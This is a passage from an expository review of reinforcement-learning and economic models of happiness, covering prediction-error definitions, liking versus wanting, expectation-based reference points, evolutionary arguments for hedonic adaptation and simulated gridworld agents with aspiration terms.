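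Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 receives a reward of 1 at every step. Its correct value estimate is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Once it has learned this value, its happiness, the prediction error, is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. If the reward unexpectedly rises to 2 and stays there, its happiness at that step is 2 + 9 − 10 = +1. The agent raises its value estimate in response to the error, and once the estimate reaches 20, happiness is 2 + 18 − 20 = 0 again.

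This agent adapts much more slowly than one that predicts only the next reward, because its value estimate has to climb by 10, while the simpler agent's expectation has to climb by only 1. At a learning rate of 0.2, each error is 0.98 times the one before, so the pleasure takes about 34 steps to halve, compared with three for the simpler agent. If two agents learn in this step-by-step way at the same rate, the one that cares more about the distant future takes longer to get used to a rise in reward.

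Under this theory, an employee who learns of a pay rise in advance is happier when she hears the news, not when the larger payments begin. Suppose she earns 1 a month and believes a letter in March that says she will earn 2 from April. Her happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = +9 in March and 0 in April, when the first larger payment arrives. In the wage data, some of the extra satisfaction also came before the rise, but some lasted for years after it.

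Daswani and Leike divide happiness into two parts, payout and good news. Payout is the reward minus the reward the agent expected at that step. Good news is the improvement in the agent's estimate of its future rewards, which is then discounted. The unannounced rise gives a payout of 1 and, at first, no good news. The letter gives a payout of 0 and good news of 10, discounted to 9.

The two parts, payout and news, can have opposite signs. In one example, Mary is on a budget flight when an attendant gives her a free drink. As she starts on it, she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall. In another example, Alice has joined a drug trial and knows that the real drug gives intense pleasure now and a worse life later. Each morning's injection feels better than the last, but she is unhappier each time because the pleasure is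 evidence that she is not in the placebo group. An agent can therefore be unhappy the whole time its rewards are rising. It can also be happy while its rewards fall, as when someone does painful work that makes a good harvest more likely.

Payout and good news can each come from luck or from pessimism. Luck is the amount by which an outcome exceeds the true average, and pessimism here is the amount by which the agent's expectation falls short of it. Suppose a coin flip pays 0 or 2, so the true average is 1, and a gloomy player expects only 0.5. When she wins 2, she gets 1.5 more than she expected, of which 1 is luck and 0.5 is pessimism. When she gets nothing, her luck is −1 and her pessimism still contributes +0.5. Over many flips the luck cancels out, leaving an average of +0.5 until she learns from the results and her expectation rises to 1. On this definition, adaptation is the loss of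 pessimism through learning. An optimist's pessimism is negative, so learning makes her feel better.

Mary's fear of flying helps her for the same reason. If she was sure from the start that the plane would crash, the announcement hardly changes what she expects, so she is happy about the drink.

Low expectations do not reliably make an agent happy, though, because they also affect what it tries. Daswani and Leike describe a world with two places and a discount factor of 0.5. Staying in the first place gives a reward of 0. Moving to the second gives a reward of −1, after which the agent can collect a reward of 2 at every step. An agent that is slightly pessimistic about moving stays where it is, and its happiness remains 0 for ever. A slightly optimistic agent moves and has a happiness of about −1 for one step, then about +2, which fades as it learns. At the learning rate of 0.1 they use,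 this happiness takes 13 or 14 steps to halve. As they say, it is arguable which agent has had the happier life, but it is not obviously the pessimist.

### Why an agent that knows its world averages zero

Suppose a steady reward of 1 is replaced by a coin flip between 0 and 2. The average is still 1, so the correct value is still 10. Heads gives an error of 2 + 9 − 10 = +1, and tails gives 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. The agent keeps having good and bad moments, but they average zero. If the flip were between 0 and 4 instead, the value would be 20 and the errors would be +2 and −2. The agent with more reward would have larger swings around the same average.

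Daswani and Leike prove that this holds for every environment and every way of behaving, provided that the agent knows the environment and its value estimate describes the behaviour it actually follows. The proof needs only the consistency condition:

1. Because the agent knows its world, its old value estimate equals the true average of (next reward + discount factor × next value), taken over everything that could happen next.
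2. Its happiness is the reward it gets plus the discounted next value, minus the old estimate.
3. The old estimate is already a fixed number when the step begins. So average happiness equals the true average of (next reward + discount factor × next value), minus the old estimate.
4. By step 1, those two quantities are equal, and average happiness is zero.

The argument holds for rewards of any size, so it applies equally to a prisoner and a king who each know their surroundings. If the world also contains no chance, luck can't cause swings in happiness, which is zero at every step.

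The trained monkey is only an apparent counterexample. The light still gives it a positive error, and nothing gives it a negative one, because the model assigns no value to the time before the light. Suppose that in each minute there is a one in ten chance that a light worth 10 comes on. An agent that knows this expects an average of 1 per minute. Its error is +9 in a minute with a light and −1 in a minute without one, so its average error is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The pleasure of each light is real, but slight disappointment in the minutes without one offsets it on average.

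Their other proposition concerns an agent that estimates the value of the best possible behaviour but behaves differently. This is common in practice, because an agent has to try apparently worse actions now and then to find out whether they really are worse, and a popular algorithm called Q-learning estimates what the agent could earn if it always chose the best action. Once such an agent's estimates are correct, its expected happiness is zero or less. Its happiness is the reward plus the discounted best value afterwards, minus its old estimate. That estimate is already the most it could earn on average from that point, so the average difference cannot be positive, whatever the agent does next.

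For example, suppose an agent chooses at each step between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, and picks the worse one a tenth of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, always picking the better one is worth 20. If the agent's forecast assumes it will do so, each good choice gives an error of 2 + 18 − 20 = 0 and each bad one gives 1 + 18 − 20 = −1, so its average happiness is permanently −0.1. If its forecast includes its own mistakes, as in the algorithm SARSA, the value is 19. Good choices then give +0.1 and bad ones −0.9, so its average happiness is zero, even though it collects the same rewards.

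So even on this definition, an agent can know everything and stay below the neutral point. In the panel surveys, unemployed people's satisfaction stays low long after their situation has stopped surprising them, and the definition can account for only some of these cases. Someone who could get a job by searching harder, and who measures each day against that possibility, continues to have a negative average error. But if nobody will hire her whatever she does, even the best behaviour open to her leaves her without work, so her average error is zero once her estimate is correct.

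### Why not say that happiness is reward?

Daswani and Leike's main argument against the simpler view, that an agent is happier the more reward it gets, is that the zero point on the reward scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every reward in the coin-flip example, so that the rewards are 5 or 7, raises the correct value from 10 to 60, because an extra 5 at every step adds 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. The errors are still 5 + 54 − 60 = −1 and 7 + 54 − 60 = +1. Adding the constant also leaves the ranking of actions and the margins between them unchanged. The two problems are therefore the same for the agent, yet if happiness were reward, the agent would be 5 units happier at every step in the second.

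The temporal-difference error passes this test once the agent has relearned its values. If someone adds the constant halfway through the agent's life, the agent has a run of positive errors until it relearns them, which is a simple form of hedonic adaptation. Multiplying all rewards by 3 also multiplies the errors by 3. Only the sign of an agent's happiness is therefore meaningful on this definition, and Daswani and Leike accept that the sizes can't be used to compare two agents. One agent can still work out how it would feel, with its own expectations, about what happened to another, but two agents in the same world may each conclude that the other is better off.

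One weak point in the argument is its assumption that feeling can depend only on features that affect the learning problem. Someone who believes that a life of constant mild pain differs from a life of constant mild pleasure, even if both lead to the same choices, will reject that assumption, and the mathematics gives her no reason to accept it.

The argument also works only if the agent can't stop the flow of rewards. For example, a robot might get −1 for every step it spends in a maze and nothing after it leaves. A 10-step route gives it a total of −10 and a 100-step route gives it −100, so it does best to leave quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step in the maze changes these totals to 10 and 100, so the robot does best to stay inside. Zero has a definite meaning here because it is the reward for being outside the maze. Because animals can leave places and die, the level of reward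 may matter for them in a way that it does not for an agent whose rewards never end.

### Predictable pleasures

A woman who makes herself a good cup of coffee at eight every morning can predict very accurately how good it will be. If happiness is the error in predicting reward, her happiness as she drinks it should be zero, but most people would say that she enjoys it.

She might not predict it perfectly, because some mornings the coffee is better or she is more tired. But if her forecasts are right on average, the good and bad surprises balance out, and she should dislike the coffee about as often as she likes it. Moving the pleasure to an earlier sign, as the monkeys' response moved to the light, doesn't help, because she predicted the earlier signs too. The night before, she already expected to get up, put the pot on and smell the coffee.

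Daswani and Leike avoid the problem differently, by separating pleasure from happiness, which they summarise as "pleasure = reward ≠ happiness". The coffee is a reward, so it gives pleasure every morning. Happiness is the prediction error, so only happiness disappears once the coffee is expected. This fits how people sometimes describe lives full of pleasures that don't make them happy.

If pleasure is a feeling distinct from happiness, a full account of how the woman feels has to include it. The proof that expected happiness is zero therefore does not show that her feelings average out to neutral. A person with many reliable pleasures could feel good most of the time while her happiness, in this technical sense, stayed at zero. The added-constant argument is also a problem for the distinction. Adding 5 to every reward would add 5 to the agent's pleasure at every step without changing the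 learning problem. If that is acceptable for pleasure, it's hard to see why it should be unacceptable for happiness.

### Liking, wanting and learning

Experiments on animals give better grounds for separating the pleasure of a reward from the error in predicting it. In the 1980s, the dominant theory held that dopamine produces pleasure. If it did, the disappearance of the dopamine response to predicted juice would be direct evidence that predicted pleasures fade. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts how the psychologist Kent Berridge believed this theory until his own results changed his mind.

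The experiments used facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do apes, monkeys and rats. Berridge expected drugs that block dopamine to suppress the rats' response to sweetness, but they didn't. The researchers then destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant regions, 98 to 99 per cent of it in some rats. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when someone put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do.

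Berridge called the missing part "wanting" and the surviving part "liking". *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* defines liking as the pleasure of receiving a reward, and wanting as what makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive enough to pursue. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, add learning as a third separable component. For example, hunger or stress can immediately make a cue for food more attractive, without the animal learning anything about what the cue predicts.

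Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but did not increase their lip-licking. In people, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce wanting more than liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction is wanting that has grown out of proportion to liking. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless placebos, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

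If dopamine drives wanting, then the monkeys' dopamine neurons stop responding to predicted juice because the juice is no longer a signal to learn from or act on. The monkeys may still like the hundredth drop as much as the first. On this reading, the recordings do not support equating pleasure with prediction error, although they had seemed to be the best biological evidence for it.

This evidence does not refute Daswani and Leike's definition, which concerns a quantity that an agent computes, not a particular chemical. The brain may also compute errors outside the dopamine system. The rats without dopamine could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and began to gape at it, so they must still have had some learning signal. Facial expressions are also indirect evidence about feeling. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that emotional processes can occur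 with or without a subjective feeling, so a rat's lip-licking may not mean that it feels pleasure. The milkshake ratings are more direct evidence, because those patients could say how much they liked the taste.

Dayan (2022), who co-wrote the 1997 paper, gives liking a place in the theory of reward learning. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* suggests that liking is a quick first estimate of what something will be worth in the long run. Food takes hours to nourish an animal, which is too long to wait before learning whether to take another bite. A sweet taste provides a provisional estimate at once, and later information can cancel it.

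Dayan uses a mathematical method called potential-based shaping, which gives the agent an early bonus whenever it reaches a promising state and takes the bonus back when the state ends. The agent learns faster, but its total reward stays the same. If tasting sugar adds 5 and the end of digestion subtracts 5, the animal learns quickly about sugar without overrating it in the long run.

This answers the objection about coffee more directly than a split between pleasure and happiness does. A first estimate of worth is not an error, so nothing in its definition makes it fade when the drinker expects the taste. The taste is as good a sign of worth on the thousandth morning as on the first. But this answer gives up the claim that all valence is prediction error, because it adds a level-based element to a theory of learning from errors.

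### Baselines that differ

Daswani and Leike present the return to baseline as a success for their definition of happiness. They argue that people who have won a lottery or become paralysed learn to predict correctly again, so their expected happiness returns to zero. They cite a review by Diener and colleagues in support, although it set out to revise the treadmill theory. Their own check against human ratings was inconclusive, as they acknowledge.

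They also concede that the definition does not explain why some people are habitually happier than others. It predicts the same neutral baseline for everyone who knows their world and values the life they actually lead. Pessimism could raise that baseline, but learning gradually removes ordinary pessimism. An agent whose expectations stayed below the worst possible outcome would always be happy, but they say it would not act sensibly.

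They suggest that people may differ in their hormones and neurotransmitters, which could move the baseline up or down. That would account for the constant that modellers of mood add, but the explanation would come from outside the theory of prediction. They also suggest that people in different surroundings learn to apply the words "feeling happy" to different levels of happiness. A cheerful person and a gloomy one may then have the same prediction errors and describe them differently, which is scale norming again. If someone says she feels good on an ordinary day when nothing has surprised her, she is right about how she feels under the first suggestion, but under the second she may just be using "good" for a lower level of happiness than other people would.

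## 2006 to 2022: expectation as a reference point, and why adaptation may be useful

Economists came to expectations through research on how people choose between gambles. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, in which a person judges an outcome by how far it is above or below a reference point. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Each further euro gained or lost also matters less than the one before, so the graph of value is an S-shaped curve, steepest near the reference point.

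Kahneman and Tversky did not specify how people form the reference point. Most later researchers equated it with the status quo, or what a person already has. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, equate it with what the person recently expected. On their theory, an employee who expected a salary of 60,000 dollars and gets 50,000 feels a loss, even if she used to earn less. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend also feels a loss, while someone who never expected to go doesn't. A status quo theory predicts no loss for either of them, because missing the concert leaves both with what they already had.

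The laboratory evidence mostly fits both theories. People who have just received an object at random usually value it more than people who haven't, but they probably also expect to keep it. A field experiment by John List with sports card collectors distinguishes the theories better. Inexperienced collectors overvalued the cards they held. Among experienced collectors, who are used to trading away what they get, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. This favours the theory that expectations are the reference point, although experienced collectors may differ from beginners in other ways.

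### What a fully expected good loses

Kőszegi and Rabin add a term for gains and losses to the ordinary pleasure of having something:

utility = consumption utility + gain–loss utility

Gain–loss utility depends on the difference between the consumption utility a person gets and the amount she expected. The simplest version multiplies a gain by one weight and a loss by a larger one. For example, the weights could be 1 for gains and 2 for losses, and a meal could have a consumption utility of 10.

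| | Consumption utility | Gain–loss utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected meal | 10 | +10 | 20 |
| Fully expected meal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected meal that doesn't come | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| No meal expected, and none comes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected meal no longer gives the pleasure of a gain, but it still gives the rest of its pleasure. This accounts for the woman's morning coffee more easily than a pure error theory does, and it would also allow lottery winners to stay more satisfied for decades. For gains, the formula equals the prediction error plus half the expectation, apart from the units.

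When a person's expectation is uncertain, Kőszegi and Rabin compare the outcome with each possibility in proportion to its probability. If she expected either 0 or 100 dollars with equal chances and gets 50, she has half the feeling of a 50-dollar gain and half the feeling of a 50-dollar loss. With the same weights on gains and losses as before, her gain–loss utility is 25 − 50 = −25, although the ordinary prediction error is zero. If she plays the gamble instead, her gain–loss utility is +50 when she wins and −100 when she loses, which also averages −25.

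So a person who knows the odds perfectly can have a permanently negative average. Daswani and Leike's definition rules this out for an agent that correctly values what it does. The average is negative only if disappointment at missing the 100 outweighs relief at avoiding the 0, and Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no evidence on whether it does.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, people compare an outcome with what they recently expected. A woman who learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get a long-expected 100 dollars changes her forecast at once, but five minutes later she still feels the missing money as a loss. How long such a feeling lasts depends on what counts as "recent", which Kőszegi and Rabin leave to the judgement of whoever applies the model. In their later model, in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, gains and losses come from recent changes in beliefs about both present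 and future consumption. The employee who hears in March about her pay rise therefore has her gain in March, as she does under temporal-difference learning.

Expectations should also affect what people do. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 100 dollars to a shopper and the weights are again 1 and 2. If she expected to go home with the shoes, leaving without them is a loss, and she will pay up to 150 dollars. If she expected to go home without them, the payment is the loss, and she will pay at most 67. A researcher could measure this difference without asking her to rate her feelings.

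Working hours provide some evidence of this kind. Several studies found that New York taxi drivers who earned more early in the day worked less later on. But bicycle messengers signed up for more shifts when an experiment raised their commission. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account, a surprisingly good morning puts a driver ahead of the income she expected that day, so she has less reason to keep working. If she knows her pay is going up, she expects to earn more, and she works more. These findings are about choices, however, and a driver could treat her expected income as a target without feeling much about it.

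In this theory, if nothing is uncertain and people follow the best plan they can stick to, they make the same choices as someone with consumption utility alone. Since the moving reference point doesn't affect their choices in this case, it is not obvious why people should have one.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) argue that a moving reference point helps a brain that measures imprecisely. They ask which way of turning success into happiness would lead a hunter-gatherer to gather the most fruit.

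She can see where the fruit and the dangers are today, which she couldn't know by instinct. Natural selection can therefore shape how happy a given amount of fruit makes her, but not which tree she should climb. She estimates the average happiness each tree would bring and climbs the one with the highest average.

Two limits make this difficult. A finite brain can produce only so much reward, so her happiness has a lowest and a highest possible value, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1. She also can't tell two actions apart if the average happiness they bring her differs by less than some small amount. When several actions seem as good as the best, she picks one at random.

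Rayo and Becker compare natural selection to an employer designing a bonus scheme. They mean that people whose happiness guided them to more fruit left more descendants. The best scheme lets the fewest bad actions seem as good as the best one.

Suppose one tree yields 10 kilos of fruit on average and another 9, and luck adds or subtracts a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2 kilos. If happiness rises in a straight line from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 kilos, the trees' average happiness differs by 1/20 = 0.05. Someone who can't perceive differences below 0.1 can choose between the trees no better than chance.

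If her happiness is instead 0 when a tree yields less than 9.5 kilos and 1 when it yields more, she can tell which tree is better. The better tree yields more than 9.5 kilos 60 per cent of the time and the worse tree 40 per cent, so her average happiness differs by 0.2 between them.

No other function within the same limits separates these trees further. The difference between their averages is the sum, over all possible harvests, of

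happiness from the harvest × (its probability at the better tree − its probability at the worse tree)

The bracket is positive for harvests that are more likely at the better tree, so these should bring as much happiness as possible, and negative for harvests that are more likely at the worse tree, which should bring none. With luck of this kind, the two probability curves cross only once, at 9.5 kilos, so happiness jumps from none to the maximum there.

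If she can perceive finer differences, the actions she still confuses with the best one are closer to it in yield, so the crossing point is closer to the best action's average yield. In the limit, the step is exactly at the expected output of someone who chooses well, and she is happy if she does better than that and unhappy if she does worse.

If the climate improves and the trees now yield 30 and 29 kilos, both yields will exceed a step that stays at 9.5 practically every time. Both trees then bring an average happiness of 1, so she can't choose between them. If the step moves to 29.5, the difference is 0.2 again. In a drought, every tree would leave her equally miserable until the step moved down.

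If someone always chooses the best tree, whether she has a good or bad day now depends only on luck. If luck is symmetric, she is above the step half the time, and her average happiness is 0.5 in both the drought and the good years. Rayo and Becker point out that many languages link the words for happiness and luck. Their argument doesn't establish which value is neutral, because 0 and 1 are only labels for the ends of the range, so a baseline of 0.5 could be pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

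The model also provides a basis for the weights that Helson's theory left open. The step should be at the best forecast of today's output, so past outputs should count according to how well they predict it. If conditions drift at random from day to day, the best forecast for someone who always chooses well is yesterday's output, so yesterday's output gets all the weight. If older outputs also help to predict today's, the reference point is a weighted average and adaptation can be slower. If each day's conditions are unrelated to those of the days before, people shouldn't adapt to their own past at all.

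Other people's output also helps a person judge her own choices. If everyone had a poor harvest, the weather was probably bad, and her own small harvest doesn't suggest that she chose badly. In one version of the model, the reference point is a person's own last output plus the latest change in her neighbours' average. Suppose she and her neighbours have always produced 10. If their average rises to 12 and stays there, her reference point that year is 10 + 2 = 12, and her unchanged output of 10 disappoints her. The next year their average doesn't change, so her reference point returns to 10 and she has adapted to being poorer than her neighbours.

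Rayo and Becker predict more complete adaptation than the panel surveys found among unemployed people, who stay dissatisfied. Their argument also concerns the conditions in which hunter-gatherers evolved, so it applies today only to the extent that people still have the same mechanisms.

### A wider range or a finer resolution

The argument depends on both limits. If the hunter-gatherer could perceive any difference in average happiness, however small, every function that rises somewhere and never falls would rank the trees correctly, and she would not need a reference point. Robson and Samuelson (2009) explain in *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities* that a limited range does no harm by itself, because natural selection could squeeze all outcomes into it. If the range were unlimited, happiness could rise as steeply as necessary, and even a coarse sense of difference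 would be enough.

Doubling the range is equivalent to halving the smallest perceptible difference. With a range of 1 and the trees from the example, the smallest difference in yield that she can detect is:

| Smallest perceptible difference in happiness | Fixed straight line from 0 to 20 kilos | Step that has moved to the right place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 kilos | 0.5 kilos |
| 0.01 | 0.2 kilos | 0.05 kilos |
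| 0.001 | 0.02 kilos | 0.005 kilos |

The step is always about four times as good, but the amount of fruit at stake shrinks from a kilo and a half to a few grams. An agent with a fine enough signal could therefore keep a fixed happiness function and lose almost nothing, which matters for proposals to drop the adaptive part. It would need an even finer signal if harvests varied more. A straight line covering harvests from 0 to 2,000 kilos is a hundred times flatter, so with a resolution of 0.001 the agent would again confuse trees that differ by 2 kilos.

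Rayo and Becker assume that a wider range would need more resources for the brain's reward centres, and that a finer resolution would take more energy, for example to repeat a measurement or compare the options more thoroughly. Natural selection would then favour making good use of the existing range before enlarging it. They don't estimate how much of either would be needed, so their argument doesn't show how much precision a brain, or any other system, could achieve with the resources it has.

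In an appendix to an early draft, Rayo and Becker replace the fixed range with a cost that grows as happiness moves away from some level that is best for the body. That level might use the fewest calories, for instance. If the cost grows with the square of the distance, and luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best function turns out to be

happiness − best level = output − expected output

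The right-hand side is the prediction error of the simplest learning rule. If the penalty grows with the fourth power, happiness changes by the cube root of the error, so an error of 8 changes it by 2 and an error of 1 changes it by 1. This gives an S-shaped curve like prospect theory's, but without loss aversion, because gains and losses of the same size have equally large effects. As the power increases, the curve approaches the step function.

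A change-based theory of feeling can therefore follow from costs and limited perception, without the assumption that feeling is error. The average happiness of someone who chooses well is the level that is best for the body. The model doesn't explain why that level would be above neutral, but if it is, most people will feel good most of the time.

### How the reference point could move, and whether people should notice

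Rayo and Becker describe where the reference point should be but not how a brain would get it there. In *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022) give a simple mechanism. Their agent registers only which of several bands, separated by thresholds, a reward falls into. Whenever a reward falls between two thresholds, both move a small step towards each other. If there is only one threshold, it moves up after a reward above it and down after a reward below it, so it settles at the median reward, where it is equally likely to move either way.

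With many thresholds, a reward's utility ends up equal to the share of all rewards that are smaller than it. This is the frequency half of Parducci's range-frequency theory. In one simulation, Robson and colleagues used nine thresholds and rewards between 0 and 1, at first spread evenly and later concentrated near the top. A reward of 0.5 was larger than half of the others at first, but larger than only 3 per cent of them after the change, so its utility fell from the middle of the scale to the bottom.

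Whether average utility returns all the way to its earlier level depends on the goal for which the thresholds are optimised. Thresholds that minimise the number of mistakes bring it back to one half, however much rewards improve. These thresholds are close together where rewards are frequent and far apart where rewards are rare, so mistakes among rare rewards can be large. Thresholds that take the size of mistakes into account are somewhat closer together where rewards are rare, though still closest where rewards are frequent. Average utility may then return only part of the way, or overshoot. Doubling every reward still has no lasting effect on average utility, but changing the shape of the reward distribution can.

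Large steps make the thresholds adapt quickly but keep overshooting, while small steps are slower but accurate. Robson and colleagues suggest that people should adapt slowly to things that seldom change, such as the place where they live, and quickly to the stakes in a card game. While rewards are rising, the thresholds lag behind and average utility stays high. In another simulation, rewards rose for 50,000 periods, jumped, and then fell at the same rate. Apart from a brief spike at the jump, average utility was lower during the fall than during the rise, even though the rewards were higher.

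In a well-known comparison, students in Michigan and California were about equally satisfied with their lives, but those in Michigan thought Californians would be much happier. Robson and Samuelson argue that overlooking adaptation in this way may be useful. Suppose a woman could double her harvests for life by investing effort now. If she foresaw that her average happiness would soon be 0.5 either way, she would have little reason to make the effort. In their model, people choose best when they ignore the coming change in their reference point.

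Rayo and Becker are less sure that foresight must do harm. If the reference point followed past output, a farsighted person might gather less today to lower the reference point for tomorrow's harvest. If it followed the best forecast of what she could achieve, gathering less would not help her, because the forecast would depend on the trees and the weather, not on her past effort.

Adaptation may also save attention. In *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing*, Rusk (2022) compares wellbeing to a dashboard that alerts people to changes in their situation. In this model, prediction errors drive emotions, so familiar events produce weak emotions. Predictions also fade slowly from memory, so a rare pleasure can regain some of its strength between occurrences.

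### Adaptation in simulated learners

The hunter-gatherer already knows what each tree yields on average. Dubey and colleagues tested whether a moving expectation also helps agents that still have to discover where the rewards are. Each agent's score was the objective reward it collected, but it learned from a subjective reward:

w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expectation) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration level)

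The expectation is the agent's value estimate for the action it has just taken, which the agent revises with experience. The researchers set the aspiration level in advance, and it stays the same however much reward the agent gets, so only the term with the expectation is a form of adaptation.

The agents lived in gridworlds, which are simulated floors of square cells. The standard grid was 7 by 7 cells, with walls, and the agent could move in four directions or stay put. One time in ten, it made a random move other than the one it chose. Food near the corner opposite the start gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there. Two poisonous cells gave −1, and two traps gave nothing but were very hard to leave. The best route to the food took 12 steps on average.

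Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, each in 100 versions of the world, and reported the best agent of each type. They varied the world in three ways. In the simplest version, the agent could stay at the food once it had found it. In the version for lifelong learning, each visit to the food sent the agent to a random cell, so it had to learn the way from everywhere. In the changing version, the agent could stay but the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. The average scores, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

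| What the agent learned from | Agent can stay at the food | Lifelong learning | Food moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1321.89 (644.61) | 383.38 (184.67) | 840.10 (578.24) |
| Expectation term only | 1447.47 (588.75) | 384.68 (215.28) | 1483.05 (766.75) |
| Aspiration term only | 2097.02 (219.35) | 771.84 (180.48) | 2669.08 (539.81) |
| Expectation and aspiration terms | 2067.29 (242.58) | 756.56 (179.07) | 2846.06 (587.77) |

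Adaptation gave no real benefit in the stable world of lifelong learning, where the difference was 1.3 points and the standard deviations were about 200. Its advantage of 126 points in the simplest world is also too small to be clear with 100 worlds. But when the food moved, the adaptive agent scored 77 per cent more than the plain one, which is far too much to be due to chance.

The plain agent did badly because it kept overvaluing the place where the food had been. It discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, so it comes to value a cell that gives a reward of 1 at every step at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After the food has gone, the agent gets 0 there, but the discounted value it assigns to the next step is still 99. At a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate takes almost 700 steps to halve. An agent that learns only from the expectation term, with a weight of 1, values the cell at about 0.99.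 Its estimate halves in about seven steps once the food is gone, so it soon starts looking elsewhere.

The explanation has less to do with feeling than it may seem. For an agent with only the expectation term, the learning error is

w₂ × reward + 0.99 × next estimate − (1 + w₂) × old estimate

Dividing by 1 + w₂ gives the error of an ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.99/(1 + w₂). The learning rate is 1 + w₂ times as high, and the smaller units of reward don't affect the agent's choices. The best adaptive agent in the changing world had a weight of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.9. A plain agent with a discount factor of 0.52 and a learning rate of 1.71 would behave identically. Dubey and colleagues gave every agent a discount factor of 0.99 and acknowledge that they did not examine in detail how discounting interacts with expectations. The benefit they found for adaptation is therefore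 equally a benefit of discounting the future more heavily and learning faster.

### The fixed aspiration level

Most of the gains came from the aspiration term. When the food moved, the aspiration term alone added 1,829 points to the plain agent's score, and combining it with the expectation term added another 177. In the two stable worlds, the combination did no better than the aspiration term alone.

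A fixed aspiration helps because it makes the agent explore. Suppose the agent aspires to 0.95 and starts with an estimate of 0 for every cell. An empty cell gives it 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, so the cells it has visited soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it moves on. At the food it gets 1 − 0.95 = +0.05, and it stays. Without an aspiration, all the empty cells look the same, and the agent wanders until it finds the food.

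Subtracting 0.95 from every reward shifts them all by a constant. Daswani and Leike used this kind of shift to argue that the zero point of reward is arbitrary. The shift doesn't change which behaviour is best in an environment that never ends, but it does affect an agent that is still learning, because the agent's estimates start at 0. Starting with optimistic estimates also makes untried places attractive, but Dubey and colleagues found that this did not fully reproduce the effect of an aspiration level.

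Expectation can help on a larger grid, with 13 cells on each side, where the agent with only the aspiration term scored 102.86 and the combined agent scored 130.14. In a simplified version, each visit to the food sent the agent back to the start. The agent with only the aspiration term had visited the start so often without reward that its estimate of the start's value was very low. It therefore began to avoid the food, taking three steps to reach it from a neighbouring cell instead of one. The expectation term prevents this because once the agent expects something bad at the start, getting 0 there is better than expected, and the estimate stops falling. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through also worked.

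They also tested agents on a simpler task, choosing repeatedly among ten options with uncertain payoffs. An adaptive agent did about as well as the plain one, so they left it out and compared aspirations:

| | Plain reward | Fixed aspiration | Changing aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, clearly different options | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 |
| Stable, very similar options | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 |
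| Payoffs that drift constantly | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 |

With drifting payoffs, the best aspiration rose by 0.005 at every step. The agent collected more and more reward while its subjective reward fell. This resembles a hedonic treadmill, except that the aspirations rose on a schedule the researchers had chosen rather than in response to the agent's success. In the first task, a standard method that favours options the agent hasn't tried much got the highest score, 4,876, without comparing rewards with an expectation or an aspiration.

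### From subjective reward to happiness

Dubey and colleagues conclude that agents with these extra terms perform better but are less happy. They measured performance, but their claim about happiness assumes that the signal an agent learns from is also what it feels. They note that this blurs the distinction between liking and wanting. A brain could use a low subjective reward to drive exploration without feeling bad. The rats that lacked dopamine still licked their lips at sugar, so at least one sign of pleasure can remain without the drive to seek rewards.

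The conclusion also treats zero on the subjective scale as the neutral point. An agent that aspires to 0.95 gets 0.95 less subjective reward at every step than an agent with no aspiration, so it is unhappier by definition even if both find the same food. When the options were similar, the aspiring agents chose no worse than the agent with no aspiration and differed mainly in this subtraction, but Dubey and colleagues describe them as needlessly miserable. If happiness is instead the temporal-difference error, computed from the same subjective reward, a constant aspiration has no lasting effect on it. The aspiring agent would be disappointed while it learned, but would later be about as happy as the agent with no aspiration.

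## 2013 to 2025: feeling as the rate at which prediction error falls

In reward-learning theories, how good an agent feels depends on the size and sign of its prediction error, but in another group of theories it depends on how fast the error is shrinking. On these theories, a student who is months behind with her thesis but catching up quickly should feel good.

### The speed of progress towards a goal

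The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier worked out a version of this idea in 1990. They described a person as a hierarchy of feedback loops, each of which compares the present situation with a goal and prompts action to close the gap, much as a thermostat does. In the summary by Van de Cruys, who builds on their theory, the goals run from being a good person at the top to shovelling snow off the path near the bottom. Carver and Scheier added a loop that monitors how fast the gap is closing:

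feeling = actual rate of progress − expected rate of progress

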